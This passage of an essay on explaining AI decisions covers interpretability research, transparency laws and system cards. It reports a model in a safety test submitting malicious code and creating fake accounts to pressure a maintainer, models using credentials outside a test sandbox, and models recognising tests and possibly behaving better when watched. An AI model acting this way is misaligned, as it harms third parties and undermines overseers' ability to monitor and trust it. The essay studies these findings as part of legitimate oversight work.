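This was a textbook case, though. In another case, a man was tired and short of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had evaluated how well this question would distinguish between two possible heart problems.

Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small part of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic, understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. A CV is much longer. Even at two hours each, the 400 applications in the Vienna example would take 800 hours, and the method would fail for most of them if the success rate were the same.

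### Why the researchers changed their goal

Progress of this kind has not led to a complete explanation of any large model, and two leading teams no longer make that their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team there had wanted to break models into understandable components and describe how these work together, but it now favours research that could help with safety within 18 months.

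Lindsey gives practical reasons for this. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Models also reveal less in writing, so developers need other ways to notice problems. Developers also have to investigate misconduct, such as attacks on real computer systems, and the findings often depend on what was going on inside the model when it acted.

Anthropic describes the team's goal as being able to explain models' behaviour and "to use that understanding" to find hidden problems. Treating explanation and understanding as the same thing is harmless here, because the researchers who produce the explanation also have to understand it, but the difference matters once the explanation goes to somebody else.

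Some of the new tools translate a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside it, into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of numbers into a description, and the second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse, so training favours descriptions that preserve information.

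The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although its text didn't mention this. They confirmed such findings with other methods. This was necessary because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. A description could contain an invented detail that the second copy has learned to ignore. Even an accurate description covers only what the network represents at one moment. To find out whether that representation caused the output, researchers still have to change it and see whether the output changes.

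According to Lindsey, such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already uses, but they are not reliable enough to be the main protection.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that models have a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. This may help to explain why models describe some of their own processing badly. The last-digit calculation was presumably automatic, in the way that people recognise a face without being able to describe how. If so, asking a model for its reasons could reveal some influences but never others.

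Some researchers still try to read networks directly. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examined an improved version of an older image model and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than detectors trained for the task.

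Readable neurons would be a real advance, but they wouldn't make a whole model readable, just as clear variables didn't make Haga's enormous regression readable.

### Whether any of this could meet a duty to explain

A lender that uses a language model to refuse loans can't meet its duty to explain by prompting the model for an explanation. European and American law both require the real reasons. The model's explanation may be correct, but the lender doesn't know whether it is. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance rejects such explanations for a similar reason.

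Internal inspection is more promising in principle, because researchers can test its results on the model. At present it is too slow and fails too often to be used for routine decisions. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a bank doesn't have if another company hosts the model. Even if the host supplied a diagram of features, somebody would still have to turn it into a letter that a rejected applicant could understand.

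As with other models, the bank can instead change the application and run the model again. But a language model's output is partly random, so one repetition isn't enough. Suppose the model refuses the original application in 92 of 100 runs, but in only 15 of 100 after the bank removes the missed payment. The bank can then truthfully write that the missed payment made a refusal much more likely. This works only if the bank can still run the same version of the model with the same instructions.

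Such a test reveals only the influences that somebody thought to check. If nobody at the bank tries a different name, the test won't show that the name matters.

A lender can avoid most of the difficulty by using the language model only to extract the income, address history and missed payments from an applicant's documents, and using a short formula to calculate the score. If the model misread a payslip, nobody could explain why, but the applicant could find the mistake by comparing the extracted figures with the payslip. The rest of the decision would be as easy to explain as the three-input score in the first section.

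### What the law asks of developers

The main laws on developers of the largest models mostly require documents about the model as a whole and about how the company manages the model's risks. None requires developers to explain individual outputs.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things:

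- how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people;
- what they do to reduce that risk;
- how they use outside evaluators;
- how they protect the model's weights from theft.

With each new model of this size, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outsiders were involved.

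The legislature let the developer largely decide what its framework contains, but made the framework binding. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

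Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition of these incidents covers deaths and injuries after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer.

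An episode from July 2026 would probably fall outside this definition. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted. The public knows about the episode because the institute and Anthropic both disclosed it.

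New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but will give them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois has gone further with a law of July 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. How much these audits reveal will depend on what the auditors get to see, as with New York City's hiring law.

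The EU's AI Act focuses less on catastrophes and covers many more models. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Providers of freely available open models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models pose a systemic risk. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

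In Article 53, "understanding" means knowing what a model can do, not why it produced an output. Software vendors reasonably want to know this, but Annex XII doesn't mention error rates in its list of the minimum information they must receive. The list includes the model's size, its licence and the formats it accepts. The vendor of the Vienna hiring platform could receive everything on it without learning how often the model overlooks a job in a CV.

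### What developers publish

Developers usually release a system card with each important model. This is a document that describes what the model can do, how the company tested it, how it failed and what safeguards it has. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, is a recent example. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports some of Anthropic's results. The company rated the risk of unsafe behaviour with high stakes as low. It had also put models in a deliberately weakened test environment and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it:

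| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A company choosing a model for work on its own servers can use these figures to learn how often a model respects such limits, which no explanation of a single output could show. The new version respects them far more often than Mythos 5 did, but not always, so the company still needs its own barriers.

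But the figures describe behaviour in a test, and suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 than in that of other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases an early version considered that it might be in such a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 3.1% is too low for real use. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real behaviour harder to predict.

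A system card may also contain important facts that few people will find. For example, the result about solving problems without written reasoning, which undermines one of the main ways of supervising the model, is in section 6.6.4.10 of the card.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models, including some it has not released, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. It divides this argument into separate claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, which helps critics challenge a particular claim. The company also lists weaknesses in its case, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can't count as an independent opinion. For the general public, dozens of pages on a single type of risk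 are not much more accessible than the models themselves.

Smaller developers often publish far less. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compiled 43 documentation requirements from guidelines and existing templates, including 34 from the European expert group's assessment list. From Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, they then examined ten model cards, which are shorter documents of the same kind. Five came from a set that earlier studies had praised, and five were for models that were popular in early 2025.

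All ten cards covered the quality of the training or evaluation. Almost all described what the model was for, but fewer discussed its limits. Only one reported an audit, and none mentioned explainability. Together, the five praised cards met 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five popular ones met 11. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may see the cards as marketing.

Ten cards are a small sample, and none was a long system card for a leading commercial model. Most of these developers probably had no explanation method to describe, so omitting explainability may have been partly honest. But they could have added a sentence warning users not to rely on a model's explanation of its own output.

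Large companies don't necessarily do better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave major developers an average of about 40 points out of 100 for disclosure, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. Developers were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Information about use and effects matters most if communication is to replace explanation, because it would show how often a model fails outside the laboratory.

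### Failure rates instead of reasons

The public arguably needs to know a model's failure rates more than its reasons. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can't check its reasoning, and a convincing argument may make them trust a wrong answer. Knowing that the model gets one such question in fifty wrong would help them more, because they could then ask a pharmacist.

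Knowing error rates can also help prevent mistakes that an explanation could only describe afterwards. Suppose tests show that a language model omits a job from 1% of ordinary CVs and 15% of two-column CVs. A hiring vendor that knows this can give applicants a standard form to fill in. The applicant in Vienna would then have received her 81 points and would not have needed an explanation.

The main objection is that the developer decides what to measure and what to publish. It can choose tests on which its model does well, report an average that hides poor results for one group, or redact an embarrassing result as a trade secret. California's ban on misleading statements helps only a little because it concerns catastrophic risk, so a developer could leave out the error rate for two-column CVs without violating it.

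Voluntary reports still have some value. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that the written reasoning of their newer models is less useful for supervision, even though saying so is unlikely to help sales. But readers can't tell from a report what it leaves out. Outside tests are the best remedy. For example, the UK institute's finding about test awareness changes how far one should trust the developer's own figures.

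Different people also need different failure rates. A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know how often a model breaks out of a test environment, while the Vienna applicant would want to know how often the model misreads a CV. None of the developer laws clearly requires anyone to measure how often it misreads CVs. Article 13 of the AI Act will require the hiring platform's vendor to state the accuracy of its whole system, but not before December 2027.
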